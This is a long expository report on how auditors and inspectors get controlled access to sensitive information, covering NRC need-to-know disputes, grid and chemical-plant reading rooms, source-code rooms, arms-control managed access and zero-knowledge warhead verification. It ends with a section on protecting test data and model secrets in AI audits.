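For classified nuclear information, the Code of Federal Regulations defines need to know as a determination that the recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An auditor working for the NRC easily meets this standard. An auditor whom a reactor company has hired for its own assurance may not, even with a Q clearance, because it is unclear what governmental function the audit serves. It would be safest for the NRC to commission or require the audit.

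The audited company also has considerable control over what an auditor sees. The organisation must approve a classified visit in advance, although federal inspectors and auditors on official business can arrive unannounced and show their credentials. The person who will disclose the information is responsible for deciding whether the visitor needs it, so the engineer under examination may tell a private auditor that a certain file is unnecessary.

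This arrangement works when both sides want the same thing, but in a nuclear licensing hearing, a citizens' group may oppose a company's application before a board of the NRC's administrative judges. The rules for Safeguards Information therefore allow need-to-know decisions to be reviewed. The document's originator decides first, unless the NRC's staff also have a copy, in which case the staff decide. The presiding officer can overrule either.

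A long dispute over the Catawba power station in South Carolina tested this kind of review. In February 2003 Duke Energy applied to try four assemblies of mixed oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, in one of Catawba's reactors. The plutonium would have triggered stricter security requirements, and Duke asked for exemptions from some of them. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a regional campaign group, opposed the application. Duke proposed terms on which the group's lawyer, Diane Curran, and its expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, could read the company's security submission. They read the submission after signing non-disclosure affidavits and after the licensing board issued a protective order in December 2003.

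The group then asked for protected information belonging to the NRC. The board agreed in January 2004, but the NRC's staff appealed to the agency's commissioners, who reversed the decision. In NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2004), they held that the group had not shown access to be "indispensable" to framing contentions, the specific objections that a hearing can consider. That is hard to show without having read the document. The group did file security contentions without it, and the board eventually ruled on one, but the group might have found a stronger objection with access.

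In June the group asked for more documents, and the NRC staff refused because they saw too little basis for accepting Lyman as a security expert. The refusal had some logic, since a reader who cannot use a document does not need it, but it also let one participant in the dispute disqualify another's witness. The board accepted Lyman in July, and the commissioners affirmed its ruling. A later NRC order records both that ruling and the earlier reversal. The board then let the group obtain two classified documents. The commissioners reversed that decision too, and refused to reconsider in a further NRC *Memorandum and Order* (2004).

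In one NRC hearing transcript, the board explains that it checked the wording of its ruling in advance to avoid disclosing Safeguards Information. The board's final decision on security, in March 2005, also contained such information, so the agency did not publish the full text, according to NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005). Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Anti-Plutonium Campaign Wins Concessions* presents the outcome as a partial victory and thanks Lyman for his technical advice. The public cannot judge how much his access to the documents contributed to that outcome.

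In 2008 the NRC added an expertise requirement to its definition of need to know for hearings. The recipient must need the information to argue or decide a specific contention, and must have the knowledge, skill, training or education to use it. An audit team could prepare for a similar test by listing, for each document it requests, the question the document would answer and the team member qualified to read it.

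The NRC does not always grant access, even in a closed hearing. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, opposed a new store for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could not categorically refuse to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The NRC's staff wrote a supplementary assessment that found no significant impact, but the group could not see all the material behind the finding. The commissioners refused its request for access in a hearing closed to the public, and in 2008 the group asked the NRC to reconsider.

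The dispute returned to the appeals court, where Judge Thomas (2011) considered whether environmental law required the NRC to share, in a closed hearing, information that the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure. According to ELR's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the court held that the NRC's refusal was neither arbitrary nor contrary to law. The group's lawyer was again Diane Curran, who had read Duke's security submission under a protective order seven years earlier. The court had to decide whether this kind of proceeding gave the group a right to the information, so it could rule against the group without doubting Curran's discretion.

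### The spent-fuel study

Even experts whom Congress has asked for advice can fail the need-to-know test. Reactor operators keep used fuel in deep pools of water, often for many years. In 2003, Robert Alvarez, Edwin Lyman and six colleagues argued in a journal article that if terrorists drained a densely packed pool, the fuel's zirconium cladding could catch fire and contaminate more land than the Chernobyl accident had. The NRC disputed their analysis. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for an independent study, sponsored by the NRC and the Department of Homeland Security.

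The Academies assembled a committee that could work with classified material, and the NRC briefed it on secret studies of how pools and storage casks might fail. But the NRC withheld some of the information the committee requested, including details of security measures at the plants, because it did not think the committee needed it. That was reasonable for calculating how fuel burns, which doesn't require knowing the number of guards, but the committee also had to assess the risk of terrorist attack, which depends partly on the guards. The committee stated in its public report that it could not examine several important issues, either because it could not get the information from the NRC or because it ran out of time. It recommended that an organisation independent of both the NRC and the industry examine the security measures.

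The committee delivered its classified report in July 2004. It found that an attack that partly or completely drained a pool could, under some conditions, start a fire that would spread through the fuel and release large quantities of radioactive material. Operators could reduce the danger fairly quickly by placing the hottest fuel assemblies among cooler ones and by providing water sprays. The committee also found that restrictions on sharing the NRC's analyses were slowing efforts to reduce the danger. The restrictions made it harder for plant operators and the makers of storage casks to learn about weaknesses, although they arguably had the strongest need to know because they would have to fix them.

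The Academies and the NRC disagreed for months over the public version. The Academies considered their draft safe to release, but the NRC objected that it still contained sensitive details. In March 2005, the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, sent Congress an unclassified response that disagreed with some of the recommendations and called some of the attack scenarios unreasonable. People without clearances could read this response several weeks before they could read any version of the report.

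The Academies released their public version in April 2005 and published it as a book in 2006. It contains every finding and recommendation in the classified report, some slightly reworded, and leaves out details that might help an attacker. The conclusions could therefore be public, and the Academies might have released them much sooner if both sides had agreed at the start which supporting details had to stay secret. Even then, the committee would have had no independent body to appeal to when the NRC decided what the committee needed to see. The NRC was both a sponsor of the study and the subject of some of its criticism.

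### The grid operators' petition of June 2026

In the electricity industry, the complaint is that too many people get access with too little assurance. On 2 June 2026, a group of grid operators and utilities filed the *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (Indicated ISO/RTOs, 2026) with FERC. ISOs and RTOs are the organisations that run regional transmission networks and power markets. The operators for New York, New England, the Midwest, the southern plains, Alberta and Ontario signed, along with eight utilities, seven of them in New York. The operators for California and the large mid-Atlantic region did not sign.

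FERC's rules protect a document only once FERC or another federal agency has generated or received it. Before that, operators, developers and consultants exchange much of the same information under local agreements of varying strictness. A power-flow model of one region usually includes details of its neighbours' equipment, so someone refused by one operator could get similar data from a neighbouring one. FERC decided in 2016 that the industry's existing arrangements for sharing were sufficient. The petitioners think that growing cyber threats and a surge of requests have made that judgement out of date. New York's operator alone has handled between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year recently, mostly related to connecting new projects to the grid.

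The petitioners do not propose regulatory text. They want FERC to gather evidence and then start a rulemaking, and they suggest several changes:

- a standard agreement for everyone who receives such information from an operator or utility;
- a declaration from recipients that they are actually following specified security practices, such as encryption and access controls;
- more detailed justifications from people who request CEII from FERC;
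- a requirement to try the operator's own procedure first, with FERC acting more like an appeal body;
- possibly a more restricted tier for the most dangerous material, as the Texas grid operator already has.

The evidence in the petition supports some of these proposals better than others. Its main examples are cyberattacks, such as the 2022 theft of utilities' transmission data and model files from Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that works on power projects. Checks on recipients' computer security would address that risk, but longer statements of need would not, because an engineering firm can easily explain why it needs engineering data. The petitioners also complain that FERC summarily dismissed some operators' objections to poorly justified requests, but they give no example of a recipient who went on to misuse the information.

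If requesters had to go to the operator or utility first, it would also be the first to judge their need, instead of FERC's Coordinator. The Coordinator has no commercial interest in whether a wind developer gets a network study, but a utility with its own generation business might. An auditor examining a utility's planning would have to persuade that utility before reaching anyone neutral. The Indicated ISO/RTOs acknowledge that excessive protection could keep out new entrants and hold back research. Data users on a transmission planning subcommittee had earlier criticized New York's operator for proposing its own protection requirements, according to RTO Insider's *NYISO Stakeholders Question Draft CEII Protection Requirements* (2025).

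### Foreign experts, critics and competitors' consultants

The best person for an audit may be a foreign expert who cannot get a clearance. The US government normally clears only its own citizens. In rare cases it gives a foreigner a limited authorisation, which does not extend to Restricted Data. Under a separate rule, the NRC allows authorised representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency to see national security information at licensed facilities, so their access depends on an agreement between governments. The conditions for access to Safeguards Information do not mention nationality, but an FBI records check reveals little about someone who has always lived abroad. The NRC would have to accept other evidence of trustworthiness, perhaps from the expert's own government.

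Critics of the industry face a different difficulty, because need and expertise are matters of judgement and a holder of information who dislikes a critic can decide that both are lacking, as Lyman's experience at Catawba suggests. The rules don't disqualify anyone for opposing nuclear power, and FERC even has a CEII agreement for journalists, though it strongly encourages them, without requiring them, to consult its lawyers before publishing. Access also depends heavily on a person's position. Allison Macfarlane, who wrote the 2003 article on pool fires with Alvarez and Lyman, had to work from public sources as an academic. When she chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, she could see the agency's protected analyses because her job required it.

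An auditor who also works for a competitor could pass both the clearance and need-to-know tests. Such a person may protect national secrets carefully and need the file for the audit, but still leave with a commercially valuable idea. The clearance system does not treat the second job as a problem in itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC may extend a person's authorisation to cover an assignment with another employer.

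FERC's agreement for consultants comes closer to addressing the conflict. Consultants may use CEII to advise clients, but may not disclose it to a client who lacks approval for the same material. This works for a wiring diagram, which a consultant can keep in a locked cabinet, but much less well for knowledge of which design failed, which the consultant cannot forget when advising a rival. A holder with this worry needs a conflict-of-interest rule like the one under discussion for embedded AI evaluators, perhaps extended for a fixed period after the audit. Such a rule could exclude qualified auditors, because in a small field the people who understand the technology well enough to audit it often earn their living by advising several of the companies that make it.

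## Reading rooms, on-site review and managed access

An expert who has a clearance and needs a file can still photograph it, leave it on a train, or store it on a computer that is later hacked. Controlling where the expert reads it reduces these risks. If the file never leaves one room, a thief has to get into that room, and there is no second copy to lose. A sign-in sheet or computer log records who opened which document, which helps investigators after a leak. The holder keeps the material throughout and can end access by locking the door.

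Reading rooms slow an audit down, because they have opening hours and may be far away. The computer in the room has only the software its owner installed, which may not include the auditor's own tools. If somebody challenges the audit a year later, the auditor has no copy of the documents to check.

How much the limits of on-site review matter depends on the task. An auditor can check in one visit whether an emergency plan names a responsible manager. Reproducing a safety calculation is harder because the auditor needs every input, the method, and somewhere to run it. An auditor who may take only handwritten notes out of the building could copy a hundred numbers in an afternoon, but could not copy the inputs to a calculation that uses a million.

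### Worst-case chemical accidents

American plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan includes an off-site consequence analysis, which estimates how far a hypothetical release would spread and how many people live within that distance. In the late 1990s the EPA intended to publish these analyses online. The FBI and other security agencies objected that a searchable national collection would help terrorists choose targets, and in 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act.

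The resulting rule, the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), divided the material by risk. The EPA put online the data that posed the least serious criminal risk and made the rest available on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms. The government eventually opened 55, according to a 2025 Federal Register notice.

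EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* sets out the procedure for visitors, who must show government photo identification and sign a certification. They may read the analyses for up to ten facilities anywhere in the country each month. With proof of address, they may also read those for every facility that could affect the area where they live or work. They can take notes but cannot remove or photocopy anything. Some rooms require visitors to book several days ahead so that staff can have paper copies printed elsewhere and delivered.

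Visitors do not have to pass a background check or show a need to know. The 1999 act forbids officials and certain researchers to disclose the analyses, but ordinary visitors can publish their notes. The rooms mainly limit how many analyses each person can read. Roughly 12,000 facilities file plans, so one person reading ten a month would need about a century to read them all. A hundred volunteers could do it in a year, though each would leave signatures on record. The rooms therefore protect the national collection much better than any single plant's analysis, which an attacker who already has a target in mind could read in one visit.

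An auditor can reproduce this calculation from handwritten notes. For a toxic gas, the EPA's method assumes that the whole contents of the largest vessel escape in ten minutes, so a 90-ton tank of chlorine would release nine tons a minute. The auditor writes down that rate, the assumed weather and terrain, and the plant's result, then enters the figures at home into RMP*Comp, the EPA's free modelling program, and uses census data to find the population inside the resulting circle.

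If the answers match, the auditor can conclude that the plant applied the method correctly, but confirming that the largest tank really holds 90 tons would take a visit to the plant. The monthly limit also keeps the sample small, so one reader cannot easily tell whether the plant is unusually dangerous for its industry.

The reading rooms were still open in July 2026, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, but the agency's online data tool was unavailable and the agency said it was revising it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, which opposes the agency's wider plans, complains that officials removed the tool without notice. People can still enter an address in a separate online system to learn whether an accident could affect it. A February 2026 proposal would rescind most of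 the public-information provisions that the EPA adopted in 2024 and offer limited information through the tool. The comment period closed in May, and the final rule was still pending in July.

The same proposal would reduce outside auditing of the plants themselves, so fewer outsiders could check how much chlorine a plant stores. EPA (2026) offers two options for the 2024 requirement that certain plants hire third-party auditors. The first would abolish the requirement. The second would keep it only for plants with two reportable accidents in five years, end it after ten years, and drop a two-year cooling-off rule for auditors.

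### Grid evidence on site and in digital lockers

CIP-014, a mandatory US grid standard on physical attacks, requires owners of high-voltage networks to identify the substations whose loss could cause widespread instability or cascading failures. An outside party verifies that assessment, and another review covers the threats and the security plan. Until 2022, the standard also required all evidence of compliance to stay at the utility's own facilities, so auditors from NERC, which writes the standards, and from its regional bodies had to travel there to read it. NERC noted in its *Reply Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* that no other standard had such a provision.

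The arrangement broke down during the pandemic. Some utilities refused to let auditors in, and some of those also refused to show the evidence over a secure video link, according to FERC's *Order Approving Modifications to the Compliance Section of Reliability Standard CIP-014* (2022). NERC said it then could not monitor compliance until each utility chose to lift its restrictions. When evidence can be read only on the holder's premises, the holder can stop an audit by refusing entry, whether or not it has a good reason.

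NERC asked FERC to delete the provision so that it could use its Secure Evidence Locker, a digital store it already used for other standards. A utility uploads files through an encrypted connection, and the locker immediately encrypts them and keeps them separate from other utilities' files. Under NERC's rules, nobody may extract the files or back them up, and NERC must remove them when the audit ends.

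The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of utilities, opposed the change. Its members use invented names to hide the identity of critical substations, even in internal discussions. The association feared that a hostile state could break into the locker and steal many companies' secrets at once. It also objected that utilities could not verify that NERC had deleted their files. FERC sided with NERC in June 2022, finding that confining auditors to the site when a secure alternative exists impairs in-depth review and could increase risk through late or inadequate monitoring.

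FERC answered the first objection fairly well, because NERC keeps the files separate and deletes them after each audit, and a worried utility may build its own locker. FERC's answer to the second relied on NERC's description of its own deletion policy, which gives a utility no way to check that the files are deleted.

Auditors can still read files on the utility's system. NPCC's *2023 CIP ERT Overview and Lessons Learned* (2023), from the regional body for the north-east, gives utilities three options for CIP-014: let auditors view files directly on a shared system, give them remote access to a computer that holds the files, or upload the files to a locker.

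Auditors can also limit how much sensitive material they need. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes a two-stage process for requesting evidence under the grid's cyber-security standards. The utility first submits its procedures and lists of its equipment, staff and other items. The auditors then choose a sample from the lists and request detailed records only for that sample. If a utility has 3,000 devices and the auditors sample 30, it doesn't have to share the settings of the other 2,970. A device missing from the list can never be sampled, so the auditors need an independent way to test the list, such as walking through a control room and checking that the machines they see are on it.

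Handwritten notes are much less useful to an auditor here than in the chemical reading room. A study of which substations are critical simulates the network after the loss of each one, and the model may contain tens of thousands of connection points, too many to copy by hand. The auditor can instead ask the utility's engineers to rerun the study, preferably with a change they did not expect, such as higher summer demand, then watch the run and note the results.

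This lets the auditor confirm that the model produces the reported answer and see how easily that answer changes. Checking whether the model matches the real network requires a separate test, such as comparing a sample of the model's equipment ratings with maintenance records. A locker gives the auditor more time with the files, but if nobody can extract them, the auditor still cannot load the model into independent software.

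Deletion also makes a later dispute harder to settle. As a partial remedy, the auditor can write down the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. A common type is 64 characters long, short enough to copy into a notebook. If the utility keeps the file, anyone with access can later use the hash to confirm that it is the file the auditor saw.

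### Source-code rooms and merger clean teams

In a software lawsuit, the people who read one side's confidential material work for the other side. The court therefore issues a protective order, which sets the terms on which each side may read the other's secrets. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes Silicon Valley, hears many American software cases. Its model order, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, has an optional category for source code. An expert who reads the code may not be a past or current employee of a party or its competitors, or expect to become one.

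Typically the code sits on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room at the office of the holder's lawyers. The reviewer can search the code on screen and ask for printouts of limited passages. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a 2013 patent dispute in which the court let Apple require reviewers to use its encrypted computer even for their notes. The court also approved a ban on mobile phones, after Apple promised a landline, and refused to let the other side make electronic copies. If Apple contested a printout, the other side had to justify the request.

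Even handwritten notes may be restricted. The Californian model order protects excerpts and summaries as well as the code itself, and Schulman warns in *Source code ch.24* that this may extend to a reviewer's notes. Some holders read "no copying" as a ban on writing down a single line. According to Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, Loren and Johnson-Laird (2012) discuss several restrictions in *Computer Software-Related Litigation*, including a requirement that all notes be handwritten, supervisors in the room, and limits on studying the code anywhere else.

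Lawyers sometimes agree to such terms without considering the expert's work. DisputeSoft's *Source Code Protective Orders* (2019) describes copyright cases in which each side's code is on a separate offline computer, probably in a different city, and the order forbids copying between them. The case depends on whether the two programs are similar, but nobody can view them side by side. An expert can compare samples using handwritten notes, which DisputeSoft, a consultancy that does this work, calls a last resort. An auditor should therefore test the planned method under the proposed room rules before agreeing to them.

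Outsiders may not be able to judge whether a reading room's rules were reasonable, because the rules themselves can be redacted. In the published version of *Case Protective Order* (2018), an order from a federal court in California, black bars cover much of the passage on security personnel and access to the room.

Litigants do have one advantage over most auditors, because a judge can rule on whether information was properly marked confidential. The model order prohibits indiscriminate secrecy markings. If the other side challenges a marking and the two sides cannot agree, the holder must ask the court to uphold it, normally within 21 days of the challenge, or lose the protection. The holder must also justify the marking to the court. An auditor working under an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have to sue to get a comparable ruling.

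If the notes may include formulas and constants, an auditor who must reproduce a calculation in the code can write a new program outside the room and compare its output with the product's behaviour. If the notes may contain only descriptions, the auditor has to run the calculation in the room, using software that the holder has agreed to install.

Litigation against Toyota shows how much a reviewer can learn from long access to such a room. Drivers alleged that software faults had made cars accelerate by themselves. NASA examined the throttle system for ten months for the US road-safety regulator and reported in 2011 that it had found no electronic cause. Michael Barr, an expert for the plaintiffs in a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a crash, had studied the code for more than a year in a guarded room without internet access. He testified that the failure of one software task could leave the throttle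 open. He also said that NASA had mistakenly believed the engine computer's memory had a particular protection against errors. Toyota denied a defect, but the jury found against it. Because the code could show only that the failure was possible, the jury had to infer from other evidence that it had caused the crash.

Companies also share confidential information with potential acquirers. Brundage and colleagues cite this as one example of outsiders routinely receiving sensitive information under controlled terms, and argue that AI audits could work similarly. When two competitors plan to merge, antitrust law still treats them as rivals until the deal closes, so swapping current prices or customer lists could be illegal. They often appoint a clean team of outside consultants, or employees with no role in pricing or sales, to read both companies' data in a restricted store called a clean room.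 Lawyers check the team's findings before executives see them. If the deal collapses, employees on the team may have to stay out of certain jobs for a time.

A clean team can reproduce a calculation in full because it has all the data and its own tools. For instance, it can work out how much the merged company would save by closing one of two factories and give the executives only the total. The executives have to trust the total, since they cannot see the costs behind it.

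This arrangement works partly because the buyer can lower its offer or abandon the deal if the other company withholds a file. An auditor hired by the company it audits can refuse to give an opinion, which is a weaker threat if the company can find a more accommodating auditor.

### Managed access in arms control

Hosts of international weapons inspections may have both legitimate secrets and something illegal to hide. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state made such a request in the treaty's first quarter-century, so the evidence on how these rules work comes from practice exercises and similar kinds of inspection.

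The rules are nonetheless unusually specific. The host may delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, while they watch the exits and record the vehicles that leave. Once inside, they normally have 84 hours. The host can use several measures to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

- remove sensitive papers from offices, log off computers and shroud equipment;
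- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals covered by the treaty, or their breakdown products, are present;
- use random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms to enter;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

In random selective access, the host limits how much the inspectors see, but the inspectors choose where to look. Suppose a site has 40 rooms and the inspectors may enter any ten. If one room contains a forbidden activity, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If four do, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to about 70 per cent. The method is therefore better at detecting a large programme than a small one, and finding nothing in ten rooms does not prove that the other 30 contain no forbidden activity.

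A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to address the inspectors' concern another way. It might lift part of a shroud, or let them look into a room from the doorway. An AI company that redacts a passage for an auditor has no comparable duty unless its contract creates one. What counts as "reasonable" is open to argument, but the inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received and whether it was enough to do the job, so a host that shrouds everything can expect them to report it.

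The notebook is often enough for this kind of inspection, because the inspectors may need only an upper limit. Suppose a plant's managers say that a shrouded vessel could not have made more than 1,000 tonnes of a chemical last year. The host lifts the cover enough for an inspector to measure the vessel, which holds two tonnes. If each batch takes at least a day, the vessel could have produced at most 730 tonnes. The inspector can confirm the managers' claim without seeing the recipe or the control panel, but would need a sample to determine what was in the vessel.

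The convention also restricts what inspectors do with what they learn. Each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after they leave the inspecting organisation. The host can point out confidential material in the draft report that is unrelated to chemical weapons and ask the organisation not to circulate that material. The organisation should agree where possible, but makes the decision itself.

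Nuclear inspections follow similar rules under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted in 1997, after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. A state can ask for managed access to protect information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to guard commercial secrets. But these arrangements must not stop the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If showing an item would reveal too much, inspectors may need an information barrier, a device that measures the item and displays only the agreed information.

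Uranium centrifuge plants were an early test of this approach. Centrifuge designs are commercial secrets and could also help a state seeking nuclear weapons. Under arrangements that several governments worked out in the early 1980s, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice and walk an agreed route. They look for changes to the pipework that could let the plant make weapons-grade uranium, and do not need to see inside the centrifuges.

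A harder case arose in 2015 at Parchin, an Iranian military site where the IAEA suspected past work on nuclear explosives. Iranian technicians, rather than inspectors, took samples from the building while the agency monitored them with cameras. Critics said this let Iran collect the evidence in an investigation of its own conduct. In December, the agency reported that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of what the building was for, and that Iran's extensive work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined inspectors' ability to verify what had happened there.

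## Checking a claim without revealing the secret

Under managed access, an inspector still sees part of what the host owns. For a nuclear warhead, even that may be too much, because a detailed measurement of its radiation can give away the design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also bars states that have nuclear weapons from helping others to acquire them, so they could not legally show a design to foreign inspectors. Arms-control researchers have therefore looked for tests that inspectors can use to answer one agreed question without learning anything else. A few AI companies and auditors have recently tried something similar.

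### A green light or a red light

An information barrier sits between a measuring instrument and the inspector. The instrument records the radiation from a sealed container, a processor compares the data with a threshold both sides agreed on, and the inspector sees only a pass or a fail. For example, a state may treat the exact mix of isotopes in its warheads as secret but accept a test of whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds the threshold. A pass shows that the container holds plutonium of the kind used in weapons, without revealing how far the ratio is above the threshold.

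The threshold has to stay fixed. If the inspector could move it and measure again, each answer would halve the range of possible values, and twenty answers would pick out one value among a million.

Both the host and the inspector also have to trust the device. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, separates certification, in which the host checks that the device leaks nothing, from authentication, in which the inspector checks that it works as designed and that its readings are genuine. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* points out that an inspector could steal secret data through the electronics, and a host could rig them to accept a harmless object as a warhead. The two checks conflict because the host will not hand over a processor that has handled secret data, and the inspector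 has reason to doubt a device that was kept overnight in the host's building.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began working on a device that both could trust. Their working paper *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which they tested two prototypes. Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and Britain played the inspecting state, Luvania, so no real secrets were at risk. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt-60 instead of plutonium. The device consisted of a germanium detector and an electronic unit built from ordinary commercial parts. It showed a green light if the declared material was present and a red light if there was too little or none, then deleted the data.

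A coloured light gives an inspector very little to check, so the two countries designed the device together. The host could swap any module at the inspectors' request and give them the original to take apart. Even after a measurement, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. Both prototypes worked in the exercise, but Torland supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement area, and the teams did not authenticate it. The exercise showed that the procedure can run at a working site, but it was therefore a weak test of whether a dishonest host could defeat the procedure.

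According to a second working paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the team later tested the device on real plutonium. They measured samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tried it on standard samples in 2014. By then the device could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons grade. The team also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Both governments still called the device a research tool and expected operational use to be challenging.

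Even a trustworthy device will miss some kinds of cheating, and Glaser and colleagues note that the host knows exactly which ones once the parties fix a threshold. If the agreed minimum is two kilograms of plutonium and the warhead contains four, the host could keep back almost half and still pass. Comparing the whole item with a genuine warhead would detect such cheating, but it requires a far more detailed measurement, which is itself highly secret.

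### Comparing warheads with preloaded detectors

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed making the comparison without recording the secret measurement. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without conveying anything else.

The physical version uses a beam of neutrons and a set of bubble detectors, in which passing neutrons leave bubbles that people can count afterwards. The detectors contain no electronics, which removes one opportunity for tampering. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure in detail:

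1. The parties select a reference warhead at random from a deployment site and seal it and the test item in containers.
2. They agree on the number of bubbles that a detector would register with nothing in the beam, say 5,000.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions to measure.
4. The host, who knows the design, works out how many neutrons a genuine warhead would let through to each position. The host then secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles to bring the total to 5,000.
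5. The inspector decides which preloaded detector goes with the reference warhead and which with the test item.
6. The host irradiates both items, and the two sides count the bubbles.

Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 2,000 bubbles in the detector at one position. The host preloads that detector with 3,000 bubbles, so the total averages 5,000. Such counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, here about 71, so a reading of 4,950 or 5,060 is unremarkable. The inspector could have predicted this result before the test, and so learns nothing about the warhead from it.

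If a false item lets through enough neutrons for 2,300 bubbles, the total averages 5,300, which is more than four standard deviations too high. A genuine item's total would be that far from 5,000 only about once in 45,000 readings.

The preload has to vary at random too. If the host put in exactly 3,000 bubbles every time, all the variation in the total would come from the warhead's 2,000, and the standard deviation would be about 45 instead of 71. After enough readings, an inspector could calculate the secret number from the spread. Preloading the detectors by exposing them to neutrons gives the right kind of variation.

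A dishonest host could try to prepare a detector with 2,700 bubbles instead of 3,000 for the false item, so the inspector assigns the detectors.

| What the host prepares | Average total, reference item | Average total, test item |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine item; both detectors preloaded with 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| False item; both preloaded with 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| False item; one 3,000 and one 2,700, assigned as the host hopes | 5,000 | 5,000 |
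| False item; one 3,000 and one 2,700, assigned the other way round | 4,700 | 5,300 |
| False item; both preloaded with 2,850 | 4,850 | 5,150 |

The host cannot predict the assignment, so the special detector gets the wrong item half the time, and the chance of escaping five rounds in a row is one in 32. Glaser and Goldston (2015) therefore put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. With the compromise in the last row, each reading is only about two standard deviations off, which might pass once. But if ten detectors were all off by that much in the same direction, their sum would be nearly seven standard deviations off.

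Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium cover. They used seven detectors and an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. The readings for a matching pattern scattered around that total as the theory predicts. Three altered patterns, including one with a single steel cube removed, were clearly detected. A fourth, in which aluminium replaced one steel cube, was harder to distinguish, because a genuine item would produce a result that unusual about 1.3 per cent of the time. The experiment confirms the physics for simple objects at one angle and one neutron energy, but it involved no nuclear material.

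The random assignment shows only that the items match each other. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review of the proposal by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, notes that every item could pass and still be equivalent to an empty container. The inspector needs another reason to believe that the reference warhead is real. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, which describes a related method, suggests an unannounced visit to a missile base, where the two sides pick a deployed weapon at random and move it under joint custody. A country that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to keep dummies on them. But the reference warhead must be present at every later test, so the seals and joint custody must hold for as long as inspections continue.

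Marleau and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also worry that mistakes could reveal the secret even when the host is honest. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detector would show its preload of 3,000, and the inspector could subtract that from 5,000 to get the secret figure. A slightly misaligned container would reveal less, but small errors in the same direction could add up over many tests.

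When an inspector picks at the last minute among several sealed devices, it is much harder for the host to rig the one that will be used. The reviewers thought this late choice was among the most valuable parts of the proposal, and it works with other instruments too.

### Hidden data in AI audits

In an AI audit, both sides may have secrets. The company wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the code that runs it. The auditor wants to protect the test questions, because a model that has trained on them will get a misleading score, even if the company didn't intend this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to fully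 trust an evaluation, or the evaluator's independence, if the evaluator's secrets are not protected.

The simplest arrangement is a structured query, which *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes. An outside researcher proposes a question to the company, the company approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. The researcher usually writes the question as a short program and tests it on mock data in the same format as the real data. For instance, an auditor could ask what share of last month's conversations a safety filter blocked and receive a percentage without reading any conversations.

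OpenMined, a non-profit, makes free software called PySyft for this purpose. EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined to use it to let outsiders examine a language model's non-public training data. The project was meant more to demonstrate the method than to answer a particular question. The Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies against terrorist content online, supported PySyft's development for studying the effects of platforms' algorithms, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*.

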